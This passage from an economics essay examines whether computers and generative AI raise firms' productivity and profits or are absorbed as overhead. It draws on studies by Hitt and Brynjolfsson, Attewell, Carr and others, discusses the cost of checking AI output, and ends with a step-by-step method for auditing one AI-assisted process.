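| Customers' daily saving | – | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |

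The first courier to cut its costs makes $3,000 a day until its rival catches up. How long that takes depends on barriers to entry, which are anything that lets firms keep earning more than a normal profit, such as a patent or an advantage of size. Computers can raise these barriers by helping a firm offer something its rivals cannot, or lower them by making it easier for customers to compare prices. We therefore can't tell from economic theory whether a computer that makes a firm more productive will also make it more profitable.

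### Three tests on the same firms

Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, asked whether computers had raised productivity, profits and the value consumers received. Earlier studies had examined these questions separately and with different data, so it was hard to tell whether their findings conflicted. Hitt and Brynjolfsson studied all three using the same data on 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992.

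For productivity, they estimated a production function similar to the one in the previous section. An extra dollar of computers added 86.5 cents of output a year, against 8.6 cents for other capital. Even after subtracting a yearly cost of 34 cents per dollar invested, the gain from computers was too large to be due to chance. But the margin of error around the 86.5-cent estimate spans roughly 50 to 125 cents. If the yearly cost was 68 cents, as Oliner and Sichel later calculated for a personal computer, these records would not clearly show a net gain.

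Hitt and Brynjolfsson measured profits by return on assets, return on shareholders' equity, and total shareholder return, which combines dividends with the change in the share price. They compared firms in the same sector and year and adjusted for size. Firms with more computers did not have a higher return on assets or equity. Their total shareholder return was slightly lower, by about 1.1 percentage points for a firm with twice as much computer capital, but when each year was analyzed separately, only 1990 showed a clear effect.

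They warned that the profit test was weak. If computers were as productive as the first result implied, they should have raised the return on assets by about 0.7 percentage points, but the standard error was 0.95 points. The average return was 7.2 per cent, so computers could have raised a typical firm's profits by a tenth without the test detecting it. Another test, based on how investors valued the firms, gave a positive figure for computers in all four versions, but only one was statistically significant. A later version of the study, Hitt and Brynjolfsson's *Productivity without Profit?* (1996), covered 370 firms and concluded only that computers had not brought unusually high profits.

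### Reading value from a demand curve

Hitt and Brynjolfsson used the demand curve for computers to estimate what consumers gained. A demand curve shows how many units buyers would take at each price, so it shows the most they would pay for each additional unit. For example, a bank might pay up to $10,000 for its first computer, $8,000 for a second, $6,000 for a third and $4,000 for a fourth. At a price of $7,000, it buys two and gains $4,000, because they are worth $18,000 to it and cost $14,000. If the price falls to $3,000, it buys four and gains $16,000. Of the extra $12,000, $8,000 comes from paying less for the first two computers and $4,000 from the two it would not have bought at $7,000.

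Nobody can look up what a bank would have been willing to pay. But computer prices fell so far that economists can observe how much firms bought at many different prices, and so trace the curve. For a single year, Hitt and Brynjolfsson used a short formula:

*gain = computers' average share of value added × fall in the logarithm of their price × value added*

Value added is a firm's output minus the materials and services it buys. In 1990, computers' average share was 2.69 per cent, their price fell by 0.18 on the logarithmic scale (about 16 per cent), and value added was $848.5 billion. Multiplying these gives a gain of $4.1 billion. By 1992 the gain was $7.5 billion a year, because computers made up a larger share.

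The buyers in this calculation are firms, so Hitt and Brynjolfsson relied on a result from economic theory that firms in a competitive industry pass on the whole benefit of a cheaper input to their customers. The formula gives $4.1 billion whether customers or owners receive the gain, and it gives a positive figure whenever the price of computers falls. It therefore measures the size of the gain, if purchases are a good guide to value, but not who received it. The evidence that owners did not keep the gain comes from the profit test, which could easily have missed a modest increase in profits. Hitt and Brynjolfsson showed that high productivity, large consumer gains and ordinary profits can occur together, but their data are less convincing as proof that all three occurred.

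Bresnahan used the same approach in his 1986 study of mainframes in finance. Ten years later, Brynjolfsson applied it to the whole American economy in *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*. He estimated that spending on IT produced a net benefit of $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987, or 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP, and added about 0.3 per cent a year to economic growth. He calculated the benefit in four ways and got similar answers, but all four methods assume that what firms pay for IT reflects what it is worth to them. The similar answers are therefore not evidence for that assumption.

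Attewell's objection to Bresnahan's study, that buyers may only be hoping for a gain, applies here too. Modest optimism would make a large difference. If the bank in the example overestimates the value of every computer by $2,000, its four machines are really worth $8,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000. At $3,000 each, its true gain is $8,000, half of what an economist would infer from its purchases, and it loses money on the last computer. Managers should learn from such mistakes, so it is safer to assume that buyers know what a machine is worth when it is familiar than when it is new.

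### Systems that rivals could copy

American Hospital Supply, a distributor of medical goods, was a favourite business-school example of computers as a competitive weapon. In 1976 it introduced a system that let hospitals order supplies through terminals in their purchasing departments, and for several years no other distributor offered one. Its sales grew 277 per cent between 1974 and 1984, from $915 million to $3,448 million, but American consumer prices roughly doubled in that decade, so the real increase was closer to 80 per cent.

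Attewell noticed that the company's costs had grown just as quickly. Operating expenses were 25 per cent of sales in every year from 1974 to 1984. Operating earnings (profit before interest and tax) fell from 9.1 to 8.6 per cent of sales over the same period. Net earnings rose from 4.6 to 6.9 per cent of sales, but since operating earnings did not rise, the improvement must have come from items such as interest and tax. Attewell concluded that the company had grown without becoming more efficient. He feared that firms across whole industries might do the same, spending heavily to take customers from one another without raising productivity.

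Steady margins do not prove that productivity is steady, however, because a margin is only the ratio of profit to price. If the two couriers had cut their price to $8.80 instead of $9, each would have kept 80 cents a parcel, or 9.1 per cent of the price. That is the same margin as when the price was $11 and the cost $10, even though output per hour had risen by a quarter.

The steady expense ratio is slightly better evidence for Attewell. About two-thirds of the distributor's revenue paid for the goods it resold. If it had needed less labour to handle each box, its expenses should have shrunk as a share of sales, unless wages rose faster than the price of the goods. Settling the question would require knowing how many boxes or orders the company handled per hour of work.

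Attewell's ratios also leave out the hospitals. According to *IT Doesn't Matter* (Carr, 2003), faster ordering let them cut costs by holding smaller stocks of supplies. This real gain would appear in the hospitals' accounts. The distributor probably both took sales from rivals and made its customers more efficient, but we can't tell from its own accounts how much it did of each.

The advantage did not last, because personal computers, packaged software and common network standards gave hospitals better ways to order. By about 1990, after the distributor had become part of Baxter International, senior executives regarded the system as "a millstone around their necks", in the words of a Harvard case study that Carr quotes.

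Banks had even less time to profit from cash machines. Attewell argued that a firm can profit from a new service only if it has no imitators for a while and its customers will pay extra. Airlines' reservation systems met both conditions, but cash machines met neither. Other banks soon installed their own, and competition made it hard to charge for withdrawals. Before long no consumer bank could do without the machines, although they did not bring large profits. Customers paid less for the convenience than it cost banks to provide.

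Attewell accepted that this was good for consumers, but worried that low returns would leave firms with less to invest. That concern makes sense for a single bank, but for the country it matters more whether the convenience was worth its cost. Neither the banks' profits nor their withdrawal counts measure that.

*The Red Queen in action* (Banker, Cao and colleagues, 2013) separated productivity from prices more carefully, following 30 mobile phone companies quarter by quarter from 1996 to 2005. It broke each firm's profitability into its productivity, the prices it charged relative to those it paid, the mix of services it sold and how fully it used its capacity. In the couriers' case, a 20 per cent fall in price, from $11 to $8.80, would exactly cancel the 25 per cent rise in productivity, and each dollar of cost would still bring in $1.10.

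Banker and colleagues found that capital investment was associated with higher productivity immediately and in later quarters, but with higher profitability only after six quarters. They had expected a Red Queen effect, in which imitation and falling prices wear away the profit from new technology. Their results suggest a milder effect, in which firms copy one another's investments and the whole industry benefits. The mobile market was growing quickly in those years, so a company could expand without taking customers from its rivals. The results might well have been different in an industry with stable demand.

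### Does IT still give a firm an advantage?

By 2003, American companies had spent heavily on IT, and the dot-com crash had made them doubt the results. That May, the Harvard Business Review published "IT Doesn't Matter" by its editor-at-large, Nicholas Carr. He argued that a resource gives a firm an advantage only if it is scarce, and that IT was becoming available to everyone. The capacity to process a million instructions per second cost $480 in 1978 and $4 by 1995. Firms could also buy the same ready-made software as their competitors, and with it the same ways of working.

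Carr compared IT with railways and electricity. Early on, a factory could gain an edge by building near one of the few power stations. Once the grid reached everyone, manufacturers still needed electricity, but it no longer gave any of them an edge. Carr advised companies to spend less on IT, let others try new systems first and concentrate on avoiding breakdowns.

In "IT Doesn't Matter", Carr thought that the productivity benefits of IT went to whole industries and countries instead of particular firms. If he was right, we should expect individual companies to see disappointing returns even when the technology works well.

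As evidence, Carr cited a comparison of 7,500 large American companies by the consulting firm Alinean. The 25 with the highest economic returns spent an average of 0.8 per cent of their revenue on IT, while the typical company spent 3.7 per cent. This does not show that spending less raises returns, because some industries need far more IT than others, and a successful company's high revenue lowers the percentage it spends on IT.

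The magazine then printed replies to Carr. John Seely Brown, formerly chief scientist at Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel agreed that firms had overspent and that IT alone seldom sets a firm apart. They thought the advantage came from new ways of working that IT makes possible, which rivals find harder to copy. Their main example was Wal-Mart, which by their account kept a productivity lead of about 40 per cent by moving on to new methods whenever competitors adopted its old ones. Carr also admired Wal-Mart, but because he thought it waited until a technology was proven and then bought it cheaply. Both accounts could be true if Wal-Mart was cautious about buying equipment but willing to experiment with how it used it.

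Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School objected to comparing computers with railways. Trains became about six times faster over 80 years, whereas computers had become about ten million times faster in 40. They expected such rapid improvement to keep creating chances to get ahead. On his website, Carr answered similar criticism by saying that competitors would quickly copy any improvement. He mentioned a software company that boasted of giving its clients an edge but had sold the same system to several of the largest American firms.

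Carr thought most of the industries IT was going to transform had already changed or were changing, but smartphones and generative AI came later. His point about copying holds up better, because any company can buy access to the same AI model.

Later research found that IT raised profits. *IT and firm profitability* (2009), a summary from the University of Maryland's Smith School, describes work that Sunil Mithas and three colleagues published in 2012. They studied more than 400 firms worldwide from 1998 to 2003 and found that IT spending had a larger effect on profit than either advertising or research and development. They suggested that earlier studies found no effect because most used data from before the mid-1990s, when the internet was not yet widely used.

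The extra profit came from higher revenue. Mithas and colleagues found no evidence that IT raised profits by cutting operating costs. They thought the new revenue came from offers tailored to each customer, new sales channels and greater customer loyalty. Some of this revenue probably reflects real value, because a customer may gain from a product that fits better, but some may be sales taken from rivals, like the courier's 400 parcels. The study does not refute Carr, because its data end in the year his article appeared and his claim was about the years after it.

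Investors also seem to value heavy spending on IT. *Seeking Value Through Deviation?* studied how IT investment at large American companies in the S&P 500 related to Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Firms that overinvested in IT tended to have a higher q, though the link weakened as the overinvestment grew. Underinvestment was not linked to q on average, but it was linked to a higher q in companies where the founding family held shares.

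Extra spending that raises a company's value is not excessive for its owners, even if it is more than the business otherwise seems to need. The weakening link between spending and value fits the Red Queen idea that firms gain less as they spend more. But highly valued companies also have more money to spend on IT, and a high Tobin's q, like any high market value, may reflect market power.

### Systems that rivals cannot copy

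Carr had in mind software that anyone can buy. Large companies also write their own, and a small competitor may not be able to afford the equivalent.

Suppose the couriers' route-planning software costs $500 a day to develop and run, however many parcels it handles, and saves $2 on each parcel. A courier with 1,000 parcels a day saves $2,000 and is $1,500 better off. One with 200 parcels would save only $400, so it doesn't use the software. If the price stays at $11, the large courier keeps the whole gain. It could instead charge $9.50, which is less than the small couriers' cost per parcel. Customers would then save $1.50 a parcel, but the small couriers would lose their business, and the large one might later raise its price again.

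James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argued in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020) that something similar had happened across the United States. He found a strong link between firms' investment in their own software and rising concentration, the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest companies. The top four firms in each industry benefited most. With cash machines, by contrast, every bank soon had much the same equipment.

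Maarten De Ridder's *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024) extends the argument to longer-run effects, using a model fitted to French and American data. In the model, software and other intangible capital raise a firm's fixed costs but lower the cost of each additional sale. Firms that use it well can undercut the rest, so productivity rises at first. Later, fewer new firms enter because they expect to face a rival with very low costs. Innovation then weakens and productivity growth slows. De Ridder offers this as an explanation for the American productivity surge of the late 1990s and the slowdown that followed. The account is coherent, but a model's fit to past data does not rule out other causes.

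Other economists see concentration mainly as a sign of efficiency. David Autor and four colleagues argued in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that when customers can compare sellers more easily, they move to the most productive ones, so tougher competition makes the leaders grow. They found that industries with larger increases in concentration tended to have faster technological progress, which is hard to explain if the leaders were only shutting out competitors.

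These accounts agree that the large firms' lower costs are a real gain, but differ over how much of it customers receive and whether it discourages later entrants. Concentration figures alone cannot settle this, because the large courier gains market share whether it passes on most of its saving or only enough to undercut the rest. Better evidence is whether prices fell with costs, whether the industry's total output grew, and whether new firms kept entering. If costs fell but prices did not, and few firms entered, the leaders are probably keeping the gain.

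### Who is gaining from AI

Much of the value of generative AI appears to go to the people who use it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They offered people a sum between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month, as in the earlier studies of online services. The share who refused at each sum traces a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value.

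That average rose from $98 a month to $124.50. With about 115 million adult users, the total came to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimate, put it at $183 billion by July 2026. The growth since March came entirely from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited a forecast that generative AI models would bring in $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, which they took to be revenue from consumers only. If American users gain $172 billion, sellers receive less than 8 per cent of the combined total, before paying their own costs. They also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who similarly found that innovators in the late twentieth century kept only around 3 per cent of the benefits of major technological advances. The comparison leaves out what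 businesses pay for AI, so it is a poor guide to the suppliers' total income.

The $172 billion also depends heavily on a minority of users. The median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, an eleventh of the average. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, close to the forecast revenue. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, since people who rely on AI every day may well value it far more than others. But 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500, and we can't tell from the survey whether they would have refused if offered real money.

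Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, so part of the value may come from an easier working day. If an employee finishes a report an hour early and takes the hour off, the employee keeps the gain and the firm's accounts do not change. It is unclear whether employees also gain through higher pay, since the European and Danish studies in the previous section have conflicting results.

A study of 564 companies found no link between AI use and higher operating margins, according to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*. The researchers were from Carnegie Mellon University and Larridin, which sells a tool for tracking AI adoption. The result held whether they looked for signs of AI use in company filings, job advertisements or Larridin's own scores.

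Revenue, by contrast, grew about 8 percentage points faster at companies that described their AI systems and results most specifically than at those that were vaguest, after adjustments for industry, size and earlier growth. Like the results of Mithas and colleagues, this could reflect better products or customers won from competitors. It could also mean that companies with good results are more willing to describe them in detail.

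Consultancies' surveys also suggest that companies' profits from AI are modest. The Belfer Center at Harvard cites a McKinsey report from November 2025 in which 39 per cent of companies said AI had raised their operating profit, mostly by a small amount. In a Deloitte study published two months later, 40 per cent reported lower costs and 20 per cent higher revenue. Consultancies sell advice on AI, so they have little reason to understate its benefits.

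In the Carnegie Mellon and Larridin study, shares of AI infrastructure suppliers outperformed those of similar companies by about 32 percentage points over four months. The main analysis left out five large chipmakers, including Nvidia, so that their gains would not dominate the result. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and a supplier can profit from a building boom even if its customers never earn back what they spend.

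A theoretical model suggests why firms that build products on another company's AI might gain least. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a company that provides an AI model, firms that adapt it for their own products, and consumers who buy those products. When computing becomes cheaper, the provider's profit and the consumers' gain always rise. The adapting firms' profits can fall if computing is still expensive, partly because the provider may charge them more to run the model. These firms may thus become more productive but less profitable. The result depends on the paper's assumptions, and an actual provider with strong competitors would find it harder to raise its price.

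Large firms may be better able to keep their gains. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that from November 2025 to January 2026, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60 per cent. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites earlier research linking AI investment to higher sales and more new products, but mainly at larger companies. Bessen found the same pattern for in-house software, although so far many companies only subscribe to AI tools that their competitors can also buy.

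Among firms that had adopted AI, 52 per cent used it for sales and marketing, the most common use. To find out how much of the resulting revenue comes from competitors, researchers would need to compare sales and prices across the whole industry, including the firms that lost customers.

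## Finding gains that are absorbed as overhead

Software that speeds up office work can still leave a firm with more overhead if the staff respond by doing more of that work. Suppose a furniture maker's clerks write 100 documents a day, spending 48 minutes on each, and colleagues spend 6 minutes reading each one. New software cuts the writing time to 27 minutes per document, but the firm still sells the same amount of furniture.

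| | Before | With software, same number of documents | With software, 76% more documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents a day | 100 | 100 | 176 |
| Hours spent writing | 80 | 45 | 79 |
| Hours spent reading | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Total hours | 90 | 55 | 97 |

With the software, the clerks write 78 per cent more documents an hour. If they still write 100 a day, the firm saves 35 hours a day. If they write 176 a day, the firm spends 7 more hours a day on documents than it did without the software.

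### Attewell's computer applications

The percentages in this example come from Attewell's study of 187 firms in the New York area. He looked at individual applications, each consisting of a computerised task, such as paying bills or analysing loan risk, and the employees who did it. For the 489 applications with complete figures on staff and output, managers reported that output per worker was on average 78 per cent higher than with the previous technology, and that the volume of work had risen by 76 per cent.

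The number of staff a task needs is its volume divided by output per worker. Here that is 1.76 ÷ 1.78, or 0.99, so staffing could fall by only about 1 per cent. If the volume had stayed the same, the firms could have done the work with 44 per cent fewer people. (Dividing one average by another gives only a rough figure for the typical application.)

Attewell also found that employment fell in 19 per cent of the applications he studied, rose in 20 per cent and did not change in 61 per cent. Job losses came to 1.7 per cent of the firms' total employment and job gains to 3 per cent, a net increase of 1.3 per cent. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin had predicted in 1986 that automation would leave the American economy with 11 million fewer jobs by 1990.

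The figures come from managers' reports, and managers may overrate systems they chose. It is also unclear how much of the extra work the computers caused, since a growing firm sends more invoices whatever equipment it uses, and firms often buy a new system because they expect more work. The 76 per cent is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the work that computers created. A separate study by Robert Kraut and two colleagues found a similar rise in volume.

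### Why the work expands

Some of the expansion happens because the work becomes easier. When computers made editing and drafting easier, documents went through more drafts and engineers produced more drawings before settling on a design. Office paper consumption grew twice as fast as American national output after 1979, although many people had expected offices to stop using paper.

People also use the time they save to polish their work. In an experiment that Attewell describes, people writing on a word processor made almost five times as many changes as people writing by hand. Most of the additional changes refined the wording, but independent experts judged that fewer than half of these refinements made the text easier to understand. The finished documents were no better than the handwritten ones.

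Brian Pentland found something similar among more than a thousand American tax auditors with laptops. The auditors believed the computers improved the quality of their work, though not its speed. The case files showed no improvement in quality, and auditors who used certain features worked more slowly. Many staff thought a word-processed report would make taxpayers more willing to accept an unfavourable result, but it made no difference. Auditors used word processing more in large and disputed cases, which may explain some of the slower work but not their mistaken belief about quality.

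Another cause is that the time spent reading a message falls on its recipients, not its sender. Copying a memo to 20 colleagues takes a few seconds, but if each spends two minutes on it, the firm loses 40 minutes. Attewell also saw office workers emailing colleagues who sat a few yards away, although speech can be five times as fast as typing. They did this to avoid interrupting, so the extra time was not entirely wasted.

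### When cheaper processing raises the bill

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Total spending is price multiplied by quantity, so it rises after a price cut if the elasticity is above one. If the price of processing halves and the elasticity is constant, then:

*new spending ÷ old spending = 2^(elasticity − 1)*

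| Elasticity | Quantity after the price halves | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Up 100% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

If the drop in staff time per document caused the whole rise in volume, Attewell's averages imply that demand for documents had an elasticity of about 0.98 with respect to that time. The extra documents therefore took up nearly all the time saved, and staffing hardly changed. Attewell put the price elasticity of demand for computer processing itself above one. Oliner and Sichel's figures fit this, since the share of income going to computer hardware rose while its price fell, though new uses for computers would also have raised that share.

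A high elasticity is not evidence of waste, because a buyer who pays the full price will buy an extra unit only if it seems worth at least that much. But employees seldom paid for the computing they used, because most firms covered the cost of mainframe time, software support and networks. An employee who pays nothing has reason to run a report worth $5 even if it costs the firm $50.

### Reports for managers

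Much IT spending served management. Strassmann estimated that 64 per cent of firms' IT costs went to managerial rather than operational uses. In the valve companies Weill studied, informational systems took 56 per cent of IT investment and showed no payoff. Attewell thought that business schools had taught managers to run firms by numbers, and that each request for a new machine now needed a spreadsheet and charts where a short memo had once been enough.

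Experiments suggest that managers overrate spreadsheets for comparing scenarios. Researchers asked managers and business students to plan production and gave some of them such a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet users made no better decisions than the others but were convinced that their decisions were better, even after being told about the method's limits. Other experiments found that comparing scenarios sometimes improved decisions and sometimes made them worse, so users' impressions are not reliable evidence that a spreadsheet helps.

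The number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988, and Attewell suspected that computers were partly responsible. He had figures from a large insurer that introduced email and office automation to control overhead. Many clerical jobs disappeared, but the company created many managerial ones. Some of the new work was running the systems, and by 1989 more than a million Americans worked in computer specialties.

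However, the national figures are weak evidence against computers, because the workforce was also growing and a 1982 change in how statisticians classified occupations makes the earlier and later numbers hard to compare. Paul Osterman studied 40 industries from 1972 to 1978 and found that each 10 per cent increase in an industry's computers went with a 1.8 per cent fall in clerical employment and a smaller fall in managerial employment, after adjustment for output and wages. Management must have grown for other reasons, at least in those years. Rivalry between firms may have been one, if competitors had to match each other's sales and planning staff.

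### Telling useful work from waste

Extra volume can be valuable. An engineer who produces five drawings instead of two may find a fault that would have been expensive to fix in the factory. Detailed invoices may reduce disputes. We cannot tell from Attewell's figures how often this happened, because they measure the output of each office task and not what the firm gained from it.

A firm can tell whether extra work is useful by following it to its next use. If engineers draw more, builders should make fewer late changes, and if clerks write more quotations, the firm should win more orders. A report to managers is useful if it sometimes changes a decision and the changed decisions turn out better. Pentland's study is a good model because he checked what the auditors believed against what happened to their cases. An easier test is to stop sending a report to some departments for a few months.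 If their sales, errors and decisions stay the same as in other departments, the firm can probably do without it.

### Where the time saved by AI goes

Research on generative AI has found the same gap between faster tasks and firm-level results. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations chosen because chatbots should matter most there, including software development, accounting and office work. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saving at 3 per cent, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

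Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar workers who did not use them, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours above 2 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. That alone is not surprising, since a 3 per cent time saving would rarely raise pay by as much. Their more telling result is that they also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains.

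Eighty-five per cent of users said they had moved the saved time to other tasks in their job. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. About 17 per cent of users reported new tasks of this kind in workplaces where the employer had promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 per cent where the employer had done nothing to promote them. Humlum and Vestergaard see this as the investment stage of a productivity J-curve. It could equally be the start of a permanent overhead, and records of pay and hours cannot show which.

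Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in occupations highly exposed to AI. But they measured exposure by how much AI could help with the work, not by whether workers used it, so other changes in those occupations could explain the rise.

In South Korea, employees seem to have kept much of the gain as free time. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the central bank in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, though about half saw almost no change. People who saved more time did not produce more, as the correlation between time saved and change in output was almost zero (0.008).

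Suh and Oh concluded that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. Output could have risen equally for people who saved a lot of time and people who saved little, so a near-zero correlation does not prove that AI left output unchanged. The answers are also workers' own estimates. If the conclusion is right, the leisure is a real gain for employees, and it would be a mistake to count it as waste just because the firm's output is flat.

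Scientists report larger savings, almost 7 hours a week in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 600 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. They said they put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for checking AI output. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. If a laboratory can test only ten hypotheses a month, writing 30 instead of 15 does not increase the number of results, though it may let scientists choose better ones to test.

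### The cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares two analysts who use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other sends the draft unchecked after six minutes. Counting only the analysts' own time, the second saves 28 minutes more, but someone else will have to deal with the two errors.

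To compare time with errors, Lijo calculates the cost of an error at which an AI tool stops being worthwhile:

*break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task*

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall only when an error takes less than ten hours to fix (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes).

Lijo applied this to the 2023 experiment in which management consultants used AI on a task beyond its abilities. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5 per cent were right. With AI and some advice on how to use it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60 per cent were right. At those rates, using AI is worthwhile only if each additional wrong answer does less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, which is not much longer than the whole task takes without AI. A wrong recommendation to a client would usually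 do far more harm than that.

Reviewing AI's output also limits how much faster work can become. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in GDPval, its test of AI, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that on one set of these tasks an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review someone else's. Even if AI produced a perfect draft instantly, an expert who reviewed every draft would work only 3.7 times as fast. The 2025 model GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes a draft, which lowers the limit to 3.6. Newer models can't raise that limit much unless review becomes faster or unnecessary.

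Some people do not check AI drafts, which leaves their colleagues with extra work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office in which AI speeds up first drafts, but some errors pass review and have to be corrected later. In such an office, a study that measures only the average time per draft will overstate the organisation's gain. The model is theoretical, so it does not measure how common this is. Attewell's point about senders and readers also applies. If an employee uses AI to write a report in 10 minutes instead of two hours, and ten colleagues each spend an extra 15 minutes working out what it means, the firm loses 40 minutes.

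Firms can also check too much. In a small experiment by Lijo, a cheap AI model wrote 140 financial briefs without an error. A second AI model checked every line of 20 of them and found nothing to correct. The two models together took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as the second model working alone. Lijo calculated that 140 clean briefs give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 2.1 per cent. At the costs he assumed, full checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5 per cent, so a firm could have skipped it.

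### Frey's bottleneck argument

Frey argues that the need to check AI's output will keep it from matching the productivity gains of the computer. A spreadsheet adds correctly even when it contains a wrong number, and a search engine finds documents that exist. AI can write a convincing passage that is false, and checking it takes much the same expertise as writing it. In the spring of 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers found. Frey adds that firms letting AI do the work of junior staff may later run short of experts who can check its output.

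His main example of the problem is an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. It had only 16 participants and used AI from early 2025. Lijo reports that when METR repeated the study late that year, the nine programmers who returned took about 18 per cent less time with AI. METR warned that the choice of participants and tasks may have affected this result, but it suggests that the bottleneck can ease quickly where tests make the work easy to check.

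Frey also overstates the contrast with computers, because the firms Attewell studied used up much of what computers saved them on extra documents only a few years before productivity surged in the late 1990s.

### Faster code at Google

Google has one of the largest gaps between the share of a task done by AI and the reported effect on the work as a whole. *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (The Decoder) reports that the company's programmers review the AI-written code, and that one complicated migration took a sixth of the time a similar one had taken a year earlier. Yet *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

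AI can make coding much faster without making research much faster. Suppose that writing code takes up 30 per cent of a research project and AI makes it six times faster. The project then takes 75 per cent of its former time, or 85 per cent if reviewing the extra code adds back 10 per cent. If the team also has to wait for computers to run its experiments, most of the remaining time saved may disappear. On the other hand, DeepMind judged its progress by an index of its models' abilities, which had risen steadily. If each advance is harder than the last, steady progress may require faster work.

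In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. The help may have grown since the October report. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and more frequent releases could mean larger advances or just more versions, like the extra drafts in Attewell's offices. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has accelerated discovery, describes a similar gap as "somewhat of a puzzle". AI can now improve solutions to many technical problems very cheaply, but METR had not seen the large acceleration in overall progress that it expected.

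### Savings that became output

In other workplaces, faster tasks did lead to more output. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by the International Center for Law & Economics, describes three field experiments with almost 5,000 software developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks a week. It also covers a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, in which accountants who used AI supported 18 per cent more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. They moved about 9 per cent of their hours from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients.

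The developers' result is stronger evidence that AI caused the increase, because it comes from experiments, whereas accountants who adopted AI may already have differed from those who didn't. But the accountants' output is closer to what a firm sells, because clients can use the extra support, while a completed programming task may be a change that nobody needed. The accountants' ledgers also became 12 per cent more detailed. The added detail is valuable if it helps someone find an error or make a decision, but otherwise it resembles the tax auditors' polished reports.

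### How to audit one process

Suppose a company uses AI to write its replies to warranty claims. It settles 500 claims a month both before and after.

| Hours a month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing replies | 250 | 100 |
| Checking them | 50 | 110 |
| Reading by other departments | 40 | 80 |
| Correcting mistakes | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 360 | 330 |
| Minutes per settled claim | 43 | 40 |

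Writing takes 60 per cent less time, but the whole process takes only 8 per cent less. An auditor could reach that figure, and judge what it is worth, in six steps:

1. Choose a result that matters outside the process, such as a settled claim or a delivered order. Do not count drafts, messages or lines of code.
2. Record the hours of everyone involved, including those who check, read and correct the work. Use observed times, since the programmers in METR's first study misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. List the cost of software and support separately.
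3. Compare similar cases handled with and without AI over the same period, assigning them at random if possible. A simple comparison of before and after may pick up a change in the number or difficulty of claims.
4. Ask someone who does not know which cases used AI to look for errors in a sample of both. If AI saves time but lets through more errors, calculate the break-even cost of an error. Before dropping checks altogether, examine enough drafts. It takes about 300 without a single error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.
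5. Find out where the saved hours went. They may have reduced the payroll, gone into other work or given staff an easier day. If they went into other work, apply the first step to that work too.
6. Withhold the extra documents from some teams for a few months, and compare their sales, errors and decisions with those of the rest. If sales fall in the teams that go without, find out whether competitors gained the customers.

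## Telling an arms race from useful competition

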